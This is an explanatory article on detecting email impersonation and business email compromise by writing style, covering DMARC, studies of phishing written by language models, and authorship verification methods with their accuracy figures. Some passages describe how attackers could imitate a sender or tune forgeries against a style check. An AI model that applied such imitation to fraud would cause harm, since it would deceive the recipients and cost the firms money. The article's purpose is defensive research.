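# Detecting impersonation by writing style when attackers and defenders both use language models

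## Email impersonation and the idea of a style check

Email impersonation means sending messages in another person's name, usually to get the recipient to send money, hand over data or open a malicious link. It is easy because the sender's software fills in the name and address shown on an email. Mail providers have added checks on where a message comes from. A style check instead compares a new message with a stored description of how the claimed sender usually writes, and flags large deviations. The idea comes from stylometry, the measurement of writing style through features such as word choice, punctuation and sentence structure. Researchers had built style checks for email before language models could write passable business mail. Attackers can now use these models to copy a person's style from a few samples, and honest senders use them to draft their own messages.

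Take an invented example. Dana Whitlock is the finance director of a small manufacturer, and her colleague Tom pays its suppliers. One Tuesday morning Tom receives this:

> Hi Tom, can you get the Corvane invoice paid today? Their bank details have changed, new ones attached. I'm in meetings till 4 so email is best. Thanks, D.

If an attacker wrote the message and Tom pays, the firm has suffered business email compromise, a fraud in which a forged or hijacked email gets an organisation to send money or data. Tom can't tell from the request alone whether it is genuine, because suppliers do change banks and directors do sit in meetings.

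### Three ways to write as Dana

The attacker may register a lookalike domain (the part of an address after the @ sign), perhaps the firm's own with an added hyphen, and send email from it. A simpler method is to write from an address that doesn't resemble the firm's and put "Dana Whitlock" in the display name, the field that many mail programs show in place of the address.

When an attacker spoofs Dana's address, Tom sees her real address in the "From" line, but the message comes from a server unconnected to her firm.

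A compromised account is a genuine account under the attacker's control. Here the attacker has Dana's password or has hijacked her logged-in session, and writes from her mailbox. Tom may even receive the message as a reply in a thread he and Dana started.

Mail servers use a set of automatic checks, called sender authentication, to detect spoofed addresses. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server verifies with a key that the domain's owner has published. Neither check ensures that the domain it verifies is the one Tom sees. SPF checks a return address in the delivery instructions, and a DKIM signature can name any domain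 whose key the signer holds. An attacker could therefore pass both checks for their own domain and still display Dana's address.

A third standard, DMARC, closes that gap. The version now in force, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), requires that a message pass SPF or DKIM and that the passing domain match the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also publish a request to quarantine messages that fail, reject them or do nothing.

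A spoofed message from "Dana" fails this test because the attacker's server is not on the firm's list and cannot produce the firm's signature. The failure keeps the message from Tom if the firm has published a strict request and his mail provider acts on it. Herr and Levine let providers decide otherwise, partly because some authorised mail also fails, for instance after forwarding.

The lookalike address passes authentication because the attacker owns it and can publish valid records for it. Herr and Levine say that DMARC does not address similar-looking domains or display-name tricks. Simpler defences are still available, such as a warning that Tom has never received mail from this address.

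A message from a compromised account also passes DMARC, and no stricter setting would change that, because the message does leave the firm's server with the firm's signature. A DMARC pass means that the domain's owner authorised this use of the domain. The standard authenticates domains, not people, and does not analyse content. The remaining evidence is what the message asks for, how the account behaves, and how the message reads. A style check is most promising for messages from compromised accounts.

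The defender most needs evidence from style when the attacker has access to Dana's account, but this is also when the attacker is best equipped to imitate her. Her sent folder holds years of her mail, including her mail to Tom, and the account may come with a writing assistant already adjusted to her habits.

### The present threat

Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected a mass campaign of more than a million emails, 87.7% of them to users in the United States. The attacker posed as chief executives and other senior officers of the target companies, and each email asked the company's accounts payable department for a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. The email opened with the executive's brief approval, followed by a fabricated invoice from ServiceNow, a business software company, and then an invented "forwarded" conversation in which the executive and ServiceNow's president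 discussed the purchase.

The attacker had registered a domain resembling ServiceNow's on 31 July, and the emails displayed executives' names with sender addresses that did not match them. A defender could therefore catch the fraud without analyzing style. Microsoft also points to forwarded messages that lacked the usual header data, and to a story that was inconsistent about who was sending the invoice to whom.

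Microsoft found long explanatory comments in the emails' underlying code and a very uniform template. Both are common in machine-written code, but Microsoft cautions that they do not establish how much of the content AI produced. Company and executive names changed from target to target while the story stayed largely the same, so the attacker seems to have personalised the details without trying to write like each executive. A style check might have detected the mismatch, although a one-line approval contains very little text to measure.

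Speed is also part of the threat. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated business email compromise campaign from the second quarter of the year that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Attackers could not study that many organisations by hand at that pace, so they would need software to imitate individual senders on such a scale.

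The latest official U.S. loss figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Business email compromise accounted for 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses in 2025, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.6 billion.

Just 135 of those complaints mention AI, and they account for $30.3 million, or about 1% of the losses. This share is a poor guide to how often attackers use language models, because the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it mentions AI, and someone who has paid a well-written forged invoice usually cannot tell whether a language model wrote it. The $3 billion total also does not separate compromised accounts from the other routes, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the loss a style check could have affected.

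### Whether recipients fall for it

The best recent evidence on recipients is a field experiment at a German university. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) studied 7,741 employees and counted real clicks on links in phishing emails (deceptive messages meant to prompt such actions). Starting with only an email address, their software searched the web and read the first five results. A language model condensed these into a profile of the person, and a model then chose a plausible sender and wrote a tailored message. All the models ran on the researchers' own machines, and personalisation cost about $0.03 per email.

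| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a language model | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, written by a human expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |

Personalisation mattered, and for generic emails it made little difference whether a human or a model wrote them. The human expert did far better than the models, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each email. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because they avoided the strongest models and did little tuning.

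The gap in click rates between personalised and generic emails may not be due to personalisation alone, because most people who got generic emails were employees with no public information online. Among the 600 employees who had public information but still got a generic email, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the subgroup, which suggests that personalisation does raise click rates, but by somewhat less than a near-tripling. The university had also told everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered click rates, and had exempted the sending server from its spam filter, so the filter blocked none of the emails.

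In a smaller experiment, people clicked on phishing emails written by language models about as often as on those written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded click rates of 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails with a human in the loop. The groups were too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the gap between 12% and 54% is unlikely to be due to chance.

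None of this involves imitating a known sender. In the German experiment, the senders were invented people from outside the university. The emails fitted the *recipient's* interests, and no recipient had an earlier message from the supposed sender to compare them with. Tom, by contrast, has read hundreds of emails from Dana.

Some evidence suggests that readers in Tom's position would use that experience. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of workplace detail. The participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, so their answers measure opinion rather than behaviour. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest. Of the usable answers explaining what made a message convincing or suspicious,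 46% mentioned tone, wording or formatting. One person trusted an email because its casual manner was typical of the office, while others grew suspicious of flattery, stock phrases or a greeting too formal for their colleagues. People already check style informally, mostly against the norms of a workplace.

### From a hunch to a measurement

If the email to Tom had read "Kindly process the attached invoice at your earliest convenience", he might have suspected that Dana hadn't written it and walked over to her office. A style check tries to express that kind of suspicion as a number. It needs a sender profile, a stored statistical description of how one person usually writes and sends messages. Dana's might record that she opens with "Hi", drops the verb when she is in a hurry, signs with an initial and sends most of her mail before nine. The underlying task is authorship verification, which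 means deciding whether the same person wrote a questioned text and a set of known texts. Some methods count features like those in Dana's profile. Others use a neural network to compute a style embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for other texts by the same author.

Unlike a style check, a machine-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text, regardless of the claimed author. It may flag a genuine email that Dana had a model draft, and it isn't designed to catch a forgery that the attacker wrote without one.

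Two rates describe how well a style check works. The detection rate is the share of forgeries that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine messages that it flags by mistake. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, here with forgery on top:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{forgery})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{genuine})} = \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

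Suppose the check on Dana's mail catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of her real messages. It is then 90 times as likely to flag a forgery as a genuine message. The probability that a flagged message is forged also depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that are forgeries. If the base rate is one in 10,000, a flag raises the odds of forgery from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, so more than 99% of flagged messages are still genuine.

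An attacker could give a language model twenty of Dana's emails and ask it to write the invoice request in her style. If the detection rate drops from 90% to 5%, the ratio falls from 90 to 5. If it drops to 1%, the ratio is 1 and a flag carries no information, because the check flags forgeries as often as Dana's own mail. The ratio can also shrink when the attacker does nothing new. If Dana starts drafting with a model and her real messages drift from her old profile, the false alarm rate rises.

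The attacker may go further and mount an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence and often uses that defence's own scores. The attacker runs a draft through the check and revises it until the suspicion score is low. Even when the attacker can copy Dana's style, a flag for unusual style is still useful evidence if its likelihood ratio stays well above 1 against an attacker who has her mailbox, a good language model and some knowledge of the check.

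## How software decides whether two texts share an author

In authorship verification terms, Tom has one questioned text, the invoice email, and a folder of known texts by Dana. Most verification software first cleans the texts, then hides the words that reveal their topic, turns what is left into features, and compares the questioned text with the known ones, often using other people's writing as a reference. The comparison produces a score, which a calibration step converts into a measure of how strong the evidence is. A threshold turns that measure into a decision.

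Much of this work comes from forensic linguistics, the study of language as legal evidence. The accuracy figures below all come from tests on texts whose writers were not imitating anyone, either on their own or with a language model.

### Cleaning and masking

An email contains a lot of text that its sender didn't compose for the occasion. If Dana's reply quotes Tom's earlier message, the software will partly measure Tom's style. In *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) worked with emails from Enron, the energy company whose staff mail became public during the investigation into its collapse. They removed headers, links, phone numbers, quotations, signatures, greetings and closing formulas. Removing greetings and closings can discard evidence of Dana's style, since "Hi" and a bare initial may be typical of her, but they are also the first things an imitator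 would copy. Without "Hi Tom" and "Thanks, D.", her email has only 25 words left to analyze.

Topic is a bigger problem. If most of Dana's known emails concern invoices, a forged invoice request will look like her work because of its subject rather than its style. Comparing short character sequences doesn't avoid this. As Nini and colleagues point out, the four characters "f th" occur in "if the" and "of the", which reflect grammar, but also in "grief therapy", which reflects topic.

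Masking replaces the words that carry the topic. An early technique, TextDistortion, puts an asterisk in place of every word that isn't among the most frequent in the language. A later one, POSNoise, replaces topic words with their parts of speech and keeps punctuation and function words such as "the" and "over". In an example from Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". Similarly, "Their bank details have changed" becomes "their N N have V". This removes the part of the message that should worry Tom most, so he needs another way to check it.

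Masking content words discards information, but it improved the accuracy of LambdaG, the method Nini and colleagues propose, on all twelve of their test collections, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points. Replacing the words with plain asterisks worked nearly as well as replacing them with part-of-speech labels. Most of the useful signal therefore seems to lie in the function words and punctuation.

### Character n-gram overlap

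A character n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive characters, counting spaces and punctuation. "Can you" contains four 4-grams, the first being "can" plus a space. The software counts every n-gram in a text and usually gives less weight to those that occur in nearly everyone's writing. The questioned text then becomes a list of numbers $q$, the known text a list $k$, and their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{\sum_i q_i k_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i k_i^2}}$$

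This equals 1 if both texts use the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

A variant called n-gram tracing ignores how often each n-gram occurs and looks only at whether it occurs at all. If $Q$ and $K$ are the sets of n-grams in the two texts, the Simpson coefficient is

$$\text{overlap}(Q,K)=\frac{|Q\cap K|}{\min(|Q|,|K|)}$$

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) uses 9-grams, which are long enough to span two or three short words and so capture habitual phrasing. If 45% of the 9-grams in the invoice email also occur in Dana's sent folder, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them occur in other people's sent folders.

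### The impostors method

The impostors method makes that comparison directly. The "impostors" here are just texts by other writers, not forgeries. In each of $n$ rounds the software picks a random subset of the features, measures similarity on those features alone, and records whether the questioned text $Q$ is closer to the known author's text $K$ than to any impostor text $I$. The score is the share of rounds that the known author wins:

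$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{sim}_i(Q,K)>\max_{I}\,\text{sim}_i(Q,I)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A common similarity measure is min-max, which adds up the smaller of the two texts' values for each feature and divides that total by the sum of the larger values. Each round hides some features at random, so a resemblance that rests on two or three quirks disappears in the rounds that leave them out. The version Zeng and Nini tested uses 300 features, 100 impostors and 25 rounds, and scores the known author's rank among the impostors rather than a simple win or loss.

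The method's accuracy depends heavily on which texts serve as impostors. Nini and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Oren Halvani on chat logs, in which accuracy was 92% with other chat logs as impostors, 74% with blogs, and 54% with business emails or academic articles, barely better than chance. If the impostors are all academic articles, any chat message will look more like Dana's chat messages than like the articles, whoever wrote it. For Dana's email, the right impostors would be other managers' work emails, ideally from the same firm.

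### LambdaG

LambdaG replaces similarity with probability. It uses grammar models, which are small statistical language models trained on masked text. A grammar model assigns a probability to each token (a word, a part-of-speech label or a punctuation mark) given up to nine tokens before it in the sentence. The software trains one model, $G_A$, on the known author's sentences. It then trains $r$ reference models $G_1,\dots,G_r$, each on an equally large random sample of other people's sentences. For each token $t_k$ in the questioned text, with preceding tokens $t_{<k}$, it computes

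$$\lambda_G(t_k)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\log\frac{P(t_k\mid t_{<k};G_A)}{P(t_k\mid t_{<k};G_j)}$$

and adds up the results over the whole text. A positive total means that the text is more probable under the author's grammar than under other people's.

One sentence in the email is "Their bank details have changed, new ones attached." Masking turns it into "their N N have V, A ones V." Dana often runs sentences together with a comma and drops the verb "are", so her model gives this pattern a higher probability than most people's models would. The example below uses invented probabilities, base-10 logarithms and only two reference models (in practice 30 are enough).

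| Next token | Dana's model | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Mean log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma after "changed" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| A ("new") | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| "ones" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| V ("attached") | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

These four tokens contribute 1.5. Suppose the rest of the email adds a net 0.1, for a total of 1.6. Taken at face value, this total means the email is $10^{1.6}$, or about 40, times as probable under Dana's grammar as under a typical colleague's. The calibration step will reduce this ratio, which is too large to rest on 25 words.

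Nini and colleagues argue that this should work because the word sequences a person uses often become automatic, and these sequences differ from person to person. One academic writes "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that", and neither is likely to notice. An analyst can also trace a LambdaG score back to individual tokens and colour each one by its contribution, which isn't possible with every method.

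### Style embeddings

LUAR and STAR are neural networks that turn a text into a style embedding. Nobody tells them which features to look for. During training they process many texts with known authors, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that texts by the same person end up close together and texts by different people end up far apart. LUAR samples short passages, encodes each with a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and merges the results into a single list of numbers. To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the software uses the cosine formula again, now as a distance:

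$$d(u,v)=1-\cos(u,v)$$

However, an analyst can't easily tell which traits made two texts close. Both networks also train on unmasked text, so they may learn subject matter as well as style.

### From a score to a weight of evidence

An overlap of 0.45, a win rate of 0.8 and a cosine distance of 0.3 are on different scales, and none of them is a probability. Forensic linguists want a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one person wrote both texts divided by its probability if different people did. They usually report its logarithm. On a base-10 scale, 0 means the evidence is equally probable either way, 1 means it is ten times as probable if one person wrote both texts, and 4 means it is ten thousand times as probable.

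LambdaG's raw total has the form of such a logarithm but badly overstates the evidence. Barlow and colleagues found raw values above 3,000, which they attribute to repetition. The sum counts every token as new evidence, but a writer who has left out one verb will probably leave out another, so the second omission is weaker evidence of who is writing than the first.

Calibration corrects the scale. An analyst runs the method on pairs of texts whose authorship is already known, half by the same author and half by different ones, and fits a logistic regression, which yields a shift $\alpha$ and a scale $\beta$:

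$$\Lambda_G=\alpha+\beta\lambda_G$$

Suppose Dana's firm did this with its own staff's emails and got $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.3$. The email's score of 1.6 becomes 0.48, a likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of 40. With the threshold at zero, the software attributes the email to Dana and raises no alert. But if Tom initially thought the email was as likely to be forged as genuine, he should still put the chance that he is about to pay a criminal at about one in four.

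Even that is too generous if the attacker is imitating Dana, because the "different authors" in the firm's calibration data are colleagues writing as themselves. Someone who has studied Dana's sent folder may reach 1.6 far more often than those colleagues do.

With a single threshold, software must also decide doubtful cases. The n-gram baseline in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) uses two thresholds, so it can leave pairs that score between them undecided.

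The standard measure of whether likelihood ratios deserve their face value is the log-likelihood-ratio cost. With $N_s$ same-author pairs and $N_d$ different-author pairs, it is

$$C_{llr}=\frac12\left(\frac1{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac1{LR_i}\right)+\frac1{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right)$$

Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. A system that always answers 1, meaning "no idea", scores exactly 1, so any score above 1 is worse than giving that answer every time. On the Enron emails, Nini and colleagues measured 3.63 for raw LambdaG scores and 0.43 after calibration.

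But logistic regression needs calibration data that resemble the case. Barlow and colleagues found that, on emails from a defunct technology company, it sometimes produced costs above 1 when it had only 40 calibration pairs. They propose two shortcuts that need no such data. One divides the raw score by the square root of the number of tokens. Dana's email has about 30 tokens, so its score would be 0.29, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The other, the Hapax Correction, multiplies the raw score by the share of tokens that occur only once, which reduces the score more for repetitive texts. It did at least as well as logistic regression in about 45% of tests and tended to do better on the shorter texts.

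### Accuracy on honest writing

The longest public record comes from PAN, a series of text forensics competitions that began in 2007. PAN results are often given as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair; guessing gives 0.5. On the English texts of 2015, the winning neural system reached 0.811 and took nearly 22 hours to run. *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017) reports 0.802 in seven seconds with a file-compression algorithm. The method assumes that a text will compress well together with other writing by the same person.

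The 2020 and 2021 competitions used fan fiction, with each author writing about different fictional worlds. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2023* (2023) calls that task "relatively feasible". The organisers made the task much harder in 2022. According to PAN's *Authorship Verification 2022* (2022), entrants had to match texts of different kinds, such as an essay with an email or an email with a text message, from a collection of nearly 23,000 pairs by 112 people. There were seven entries and a deliberately simple baseline, the cosine similarity of character n-grams.

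Bao and Carpuat (2024) write in *Keep It Private* that the baseline beat many of the entries, while Nini and colleagues quote the organisers as saying that it beat all of them. On either account, several years of more elaborate neural systems had brought little improvement when the two texts came from different settings.

Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven established methods on twelve collections, each with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. LambdaG came first on seven collections and second on four. The table gives accuracy for six of the collections. The LUAR figures are for a version that the researchers trained further on unmasked texts from each collection.

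| Collection | Average length of questioned text (tokens) | LambdaG | Impostors | LUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 754 | 95.5% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 868 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| Enron emails | 882 | 90.6% | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| StackExchange posts | 2,114 | 87.3% | 68.9% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 167 | 76.5% | 65.0% | 74.6% |
| News articles | 942 | 70.5% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

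The Enron result is the closest to Tom's problem. LambdaG wrongly rejected 6 of 48 genuine pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 48 pairs by different people. Used as a style check, it would have a false alarm rate of 12.5% and a detection rate of 94%, so a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 7.5 in favor of forgery. The sample is small, and the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25%. A false alarm on one genuine email in eight would be intolerable in a busy office. A stricter threshold for raising a flag would reduce false alarms but miss more forgeries.

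Newer neural networks have scored higher at verification, though partly on easy comparisons. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on text in ten languages, none of it email, without training them for the task. The best at verification, a small open language model from the Llama family, reached an AUC of 0.968, against 0.874 for the best simple baseline. But the different-author pairs were drawn from the whole pool, so some could be told apart by language or genre alone, such as a Japanese review and a German poem. When the models instead had to find an author's other texts among some 21,800 candidates, the best put a correct one in its top five for only 26% of queries.

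Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, doubts that competition results can show whether a method is reliable in a real case. He argues that PAN's texts and problems are not forensic ones, and that its tasks reward match-or-no-match answers over assessments of how strong the evidence is. He adds that a court has to be able to follow the reasoning, and describes a dispute over a will in which the judge dismissed heavily computational evidence, partly because the expert could not explain the result. A company faces a milder version of both problems. It can't assume that published accuracy will hold for its own mail without testing, and Tom can do little with an unexplained alarm.

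### Short texts, new topics and new genres

Each Enron text in this evaluation combines several emails by one person to reach a useful length, on average about 35 times the length of Dana's request. Length greatly affects accuracy. LambdaG scores 92% on Amazon reviews but 77% on Yelp reviews, which are a similar kind of writing but about a fifth as long. Some of that gap may have other causes, since the Yelp collection also pairs texts that the same person wrote years apart.

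Barlow and colleagues varied text length directly. On the technology company's emails, with 9,500 tokens each of known and questioned writing, the two shortcut corrections reduced the cost to about 0.05, which is close to perfect. On text messages with only 100 tokens of known writing, all three ways of adjusting the score gave costs above 0.9, so the evidence was nearly worthless. More known writing is easy to get, because Dana's sent folder is large, but the attacker chooses the length of the questioned message. Pooling several suspicious messages would help, but Tom may have paid after the first one.

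Topic affects some methods much more than others. Nini and colleagues built the StackExchange collection, from a network of question-and-answer sites, so that the subject of a post doesn't help identify its author. LUAR's accuracy is 61% there, compared with 81% on news. It scored 58% on masked news articles, so much of its success with journalists probably came from what they write about, although masking puts LUAR at a slight disadvantage because it was originally trained on unmasked text. Still, a style check that relies on a model like LUAR might accept a forged invoice request because Dana writes about invoices, and flag a genuine email about her leaving party.

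Changes of genre are harder to deal with because masking can't remove them. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (2022) attributes the difficulty of that year's task to differences in purpose, audience and formality, which change how the same person writes. A profile built from Dana's reports to the board would therefore be a poor guide to the notes she sends Tom between meetings. The reference texts need to match too, although LambdaG is less sensitive to a mismatch than the impostors method. When Nini and colleagues judged chat logs against reference models trained on academic papers, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points but stayed above chance.

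### The Starbuck case

In one British murder case, the other writer was trying to pass as the author. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in Nottingham in spring 2010, just over a week after their wedding. Capital FM's *Nottingham Man Admits Killing New Wife* reports that he then travelled the world for 31 months, pretending she was with him. He wrote emails in her name to her family and friends. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence with a minimum of thirty years.

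Debbie used a lot of semicolons and Jamie used few. Linguists found even more semicolons in the disputed emails than in Debbie's own, according to *Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Roemling and Grieve, 2024), so a simple count would have suggested that she wrote them. But the semicolons were in the grammatical positions where Jamie, not Debbie, put them. Roemling and Grieve conclude that he had noticed her habit and exaggerated it without seeing its grammatical pattern.

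Suppose one person uses semicolons to join clauses, as in "It rained; we stayed in", and another uses them only to separate the items of a long list. Both may use ten semicolons per thousand words. A feature that records only the rate can't distinguish the two writers, and an imitator can match the rate by adding semicolons anywhere. To match how a writer uses them, the imitator has to work out a rule that the writer probably couldn't state. The analyst also needs judgement to find such a pattern, and that judgement can be biased towards the expected answer. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) explain that, to limit this bias, they divided the work between them and restricted which texts Grieve saw.

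LambdaG should do better than a count because it scores each semicolon in its context, but the protection is only partial. When a semicolon follows a sequence that never occurs in Debbie's known emails, her grammar model falls back on shorter contexts, where her general fondness for semicolons can still make the token more probable for her than for other people. Barlow and colleagues warn that an impersonator could exploit this by repeating a known habit, because every repetition adds to the score. Their Hapax Correction shrinks the score of such a repetitive text by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, which cannot make a positive score negative. If the threshold is zero, an imitation that passed before the correction still passes, but with weaker evidence in its favour.

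## Style checks built for email and how they were tested

A mail system has to judge each message within seconds, whereas a forensic analyst can pool a writer's emails and spend days on them. Most messages are also short. In *That Ain't You*, Stringhini and Thonnard (2014) found that 78% of individual Enron emails had fewer than 250 words and half had fewer than 100. The early designers of style checks for email mostly dealt with this by also measuring other habits, such as when a person writes and to whom, and one team ignored the wording altogether.

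### IdentityMailer: checking mail before it leaves

Stringhini and Thonnard's system, IdentityMailer, examines each email before it leaves the sender's organisation and measures three kinds of habit. Writing habits include how often a person uses particular characters, 344 function words and stock phrases, and 46 terms from Enron's business such as "trader" and "gas". Composition habits include signatures, quoted replies, the hour and weekday of sending, and the websites a person links to. Interaction habits are the addresses and domains a person writes to or copies in.

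The software turns each sent email into a list of numbers and stores the list instead of the text. It then trains a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. Here the groups are Dana's emails and an equal number by other people, including her colleagues. Habits the whole office shares therefore count for little. If nobody at the firm writes on Sundays, the lack of Sunday emails from Dana doesn't help identify her.

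When an email falls on the wrong side of the boundary, the system holds it and asks the sender to prove her identity, for example by typing in a code from her phone. If Dana does so, the system sends the email and adds its numbers to her profile. If the sender can't, as when an attacker has Dana's password but not her phone, the system discards the message and may notify an administrator. A false alarm takes Dana a few seconds to clear, and Tom never learns of it.

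Stringhini and Thonnard tested the profiles on 148 Enron employees. For those who had sent about 1,000 emails, IdentityMailer flagged one in 12 genuine messages and caught 90% of messages written by other people. For those who had sent 8,000, it flagged one in 58 and caught 96%. A message by someone else was therefore about 11 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one with the shorter history, and about 56 times as likely with the longer one. These are the likelihood ratios of a flag.

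When the researchers removed the composition and interaction habits and left only writing style, the false alarm rate rose from about 8% to 22% at 1,000 emails, and from under 2% to 9.8% at 8,000. They concluded that stylometry might work in forensic cases but was not enough for this task.

The researchers also tested IdentityMailer on real attacks, using 546 spear-phishing emails (phishing aimed at a chosen person) that had got past a security company's defences, along with larger sets of spam and phishing from the same company. They put each Enron employee's name on these messages in turn, and IdentityMailer caught about 90% of them for senders with at least 1,000 emails. But the attackers had never read the Enron employees' mail and weren't trying to sound like them.

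To simulate an attacker who imitates the employee, Stringhini and Thonnard altered the measurements of the spear-phishing emails. They moved the sending time to the employee's busiest hour, changed the recipient to the employee's most frequent contact, and matched the rates of the employee's 20 most common function and business words. With all three changes, an extra 8.4% of the emails got through on average, which left the detection rate at about 82% for senders with 1,000 emails. For 65 of the 148 employees, these changes made the forgeries easier to catch.

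Their explanation is that an attacker who can read Dana's mailbox sees what she does often, but not which of those habits set her apart from her colleagues. If everyone at the firm writes "please" and "thanks", copying Dana's rate for those words achieves little and may make the forgery's other oddities stand out. They concede that an attacker who had broken into many accounts could learn which habits are distinctive and evade the system.

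This imitation was weak by current standards. It matched only the rates of 20 words, and the researchers changed those measurements directly instead of writing sensible emails that matched them. A language model with access to Dana's sent folder can change word choice, punctuation and sentence structure together.

Stringhini and Thonnard also anticipated that the system would flag legitimate mail written by an executive's assistant. They suggested learning a separate profile for each person who uses the account.

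### EmailProfiler: a profile at the recipient's end

IdentityMailer protects Tom only if Dana's organisation has installed it. In 2016, *EmailProfiler* (Duman, Kalkan Cakmakci and colleagues) proposed building the profile where the mail arrives, so that recipients could protect themselves against forged mail from other organisations too.

EmailProfiler takes 222 measurements from each message, 199 of them of writing style. These cover the frequencies of characters and parts of speech, greetings and farewells, and how the writer begins and ends sentences. The rest come mostly from the email's headers, the lines that record its origin and handling. Once Tom has 50 emails from Dana, his software trains a support vector machine on them and an equal number from other people. It stores the resulting weights as her profile and flags a new message that differs from it by more than a threshold.

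Duman and colleagues added an optional server for senders with less history. Dana could train a profile on her own sent folder and upload it. A recipient's software could then use the server to check whether a message matched her profile, even if the recipient had never heard from her.

Twenty doctoral students and professors ran EmailProfiler on their own mail. Across 215 sender profiles, accuracy ranged from 67% to 100% and averaged 93% (the paper's conclusion gives 98%). The messages it had to reject were ordinary emails by other people, so neither average measures how well it detects forgeries.

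Such messages can also differ in ways unrelated to style. The headers EmailProfiler reads include the return path, which holds an email address, and the sending computer's network address. A message from Dana's hijacked account would keep her return path, and it would also keep her network address if the attacker used her computer. Part of the measured accuracy may therefore come from evidence that is missing when the account is compromised.

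Duman and colleagues considered an attacker who sends the server repeated queries to reconstruct Dana's profile. They proposed limiting queries, perhaps to one per second, and calculated that trying every plausible combination of measurements would then take impossibly long. But an adaptive attacker needs only one acceptable message, not the whole profile, and finding one takes much less work than trying every combination.

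### Gascon and colleagues: ignoring the words

Two years later, Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues argued in *Reading Between The Lines* that an attacker who has some of the sender's text can easily forge their style, and that a lot of mail is needed to learn that style. They used only the structure of the message.

Their method records 46 types of trait. Some reflect the sender's behaviour, such as the attachments she sends and how much text she quotes in replies. Others come from her mail program, which puts headers in a certain order and breaks encoded attachments into lines of a certain length. The rest describe the delivery route, including the servers and time zones the message passed through. The software stores scrambled codes for these traits and doesn't keep the email.

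To check a message, a classifier predicts which known sender in Tom's mailbox sent it. If the email has Dana's address but its structure looks most like a supplier's, the prediction doesn't match the address, and the software raises an alarm.

The researchers compared two classifiers on 760,603 emails from 17,381 senders, collected from 92 mailboxes. The nearest-neighbour classifier looks for the stored emails most similar to the new one, while the support vector machine draws boundaries between senders. The table gives their detection rates at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000.

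| What the attacker has | Nearest neighbour | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| No emails from the sender or her domain | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Emails from someone else at the sender's domain | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Emails from the sender | 48.1% | 30.1% |

This false alarm rate is less than a hundredth of IdentityMailer's average, even for the senders it had the most data on, probably because software behaves more consistently than people do. Dana's mail program formats a message the same way whether she is relaxed or late for a meeting.

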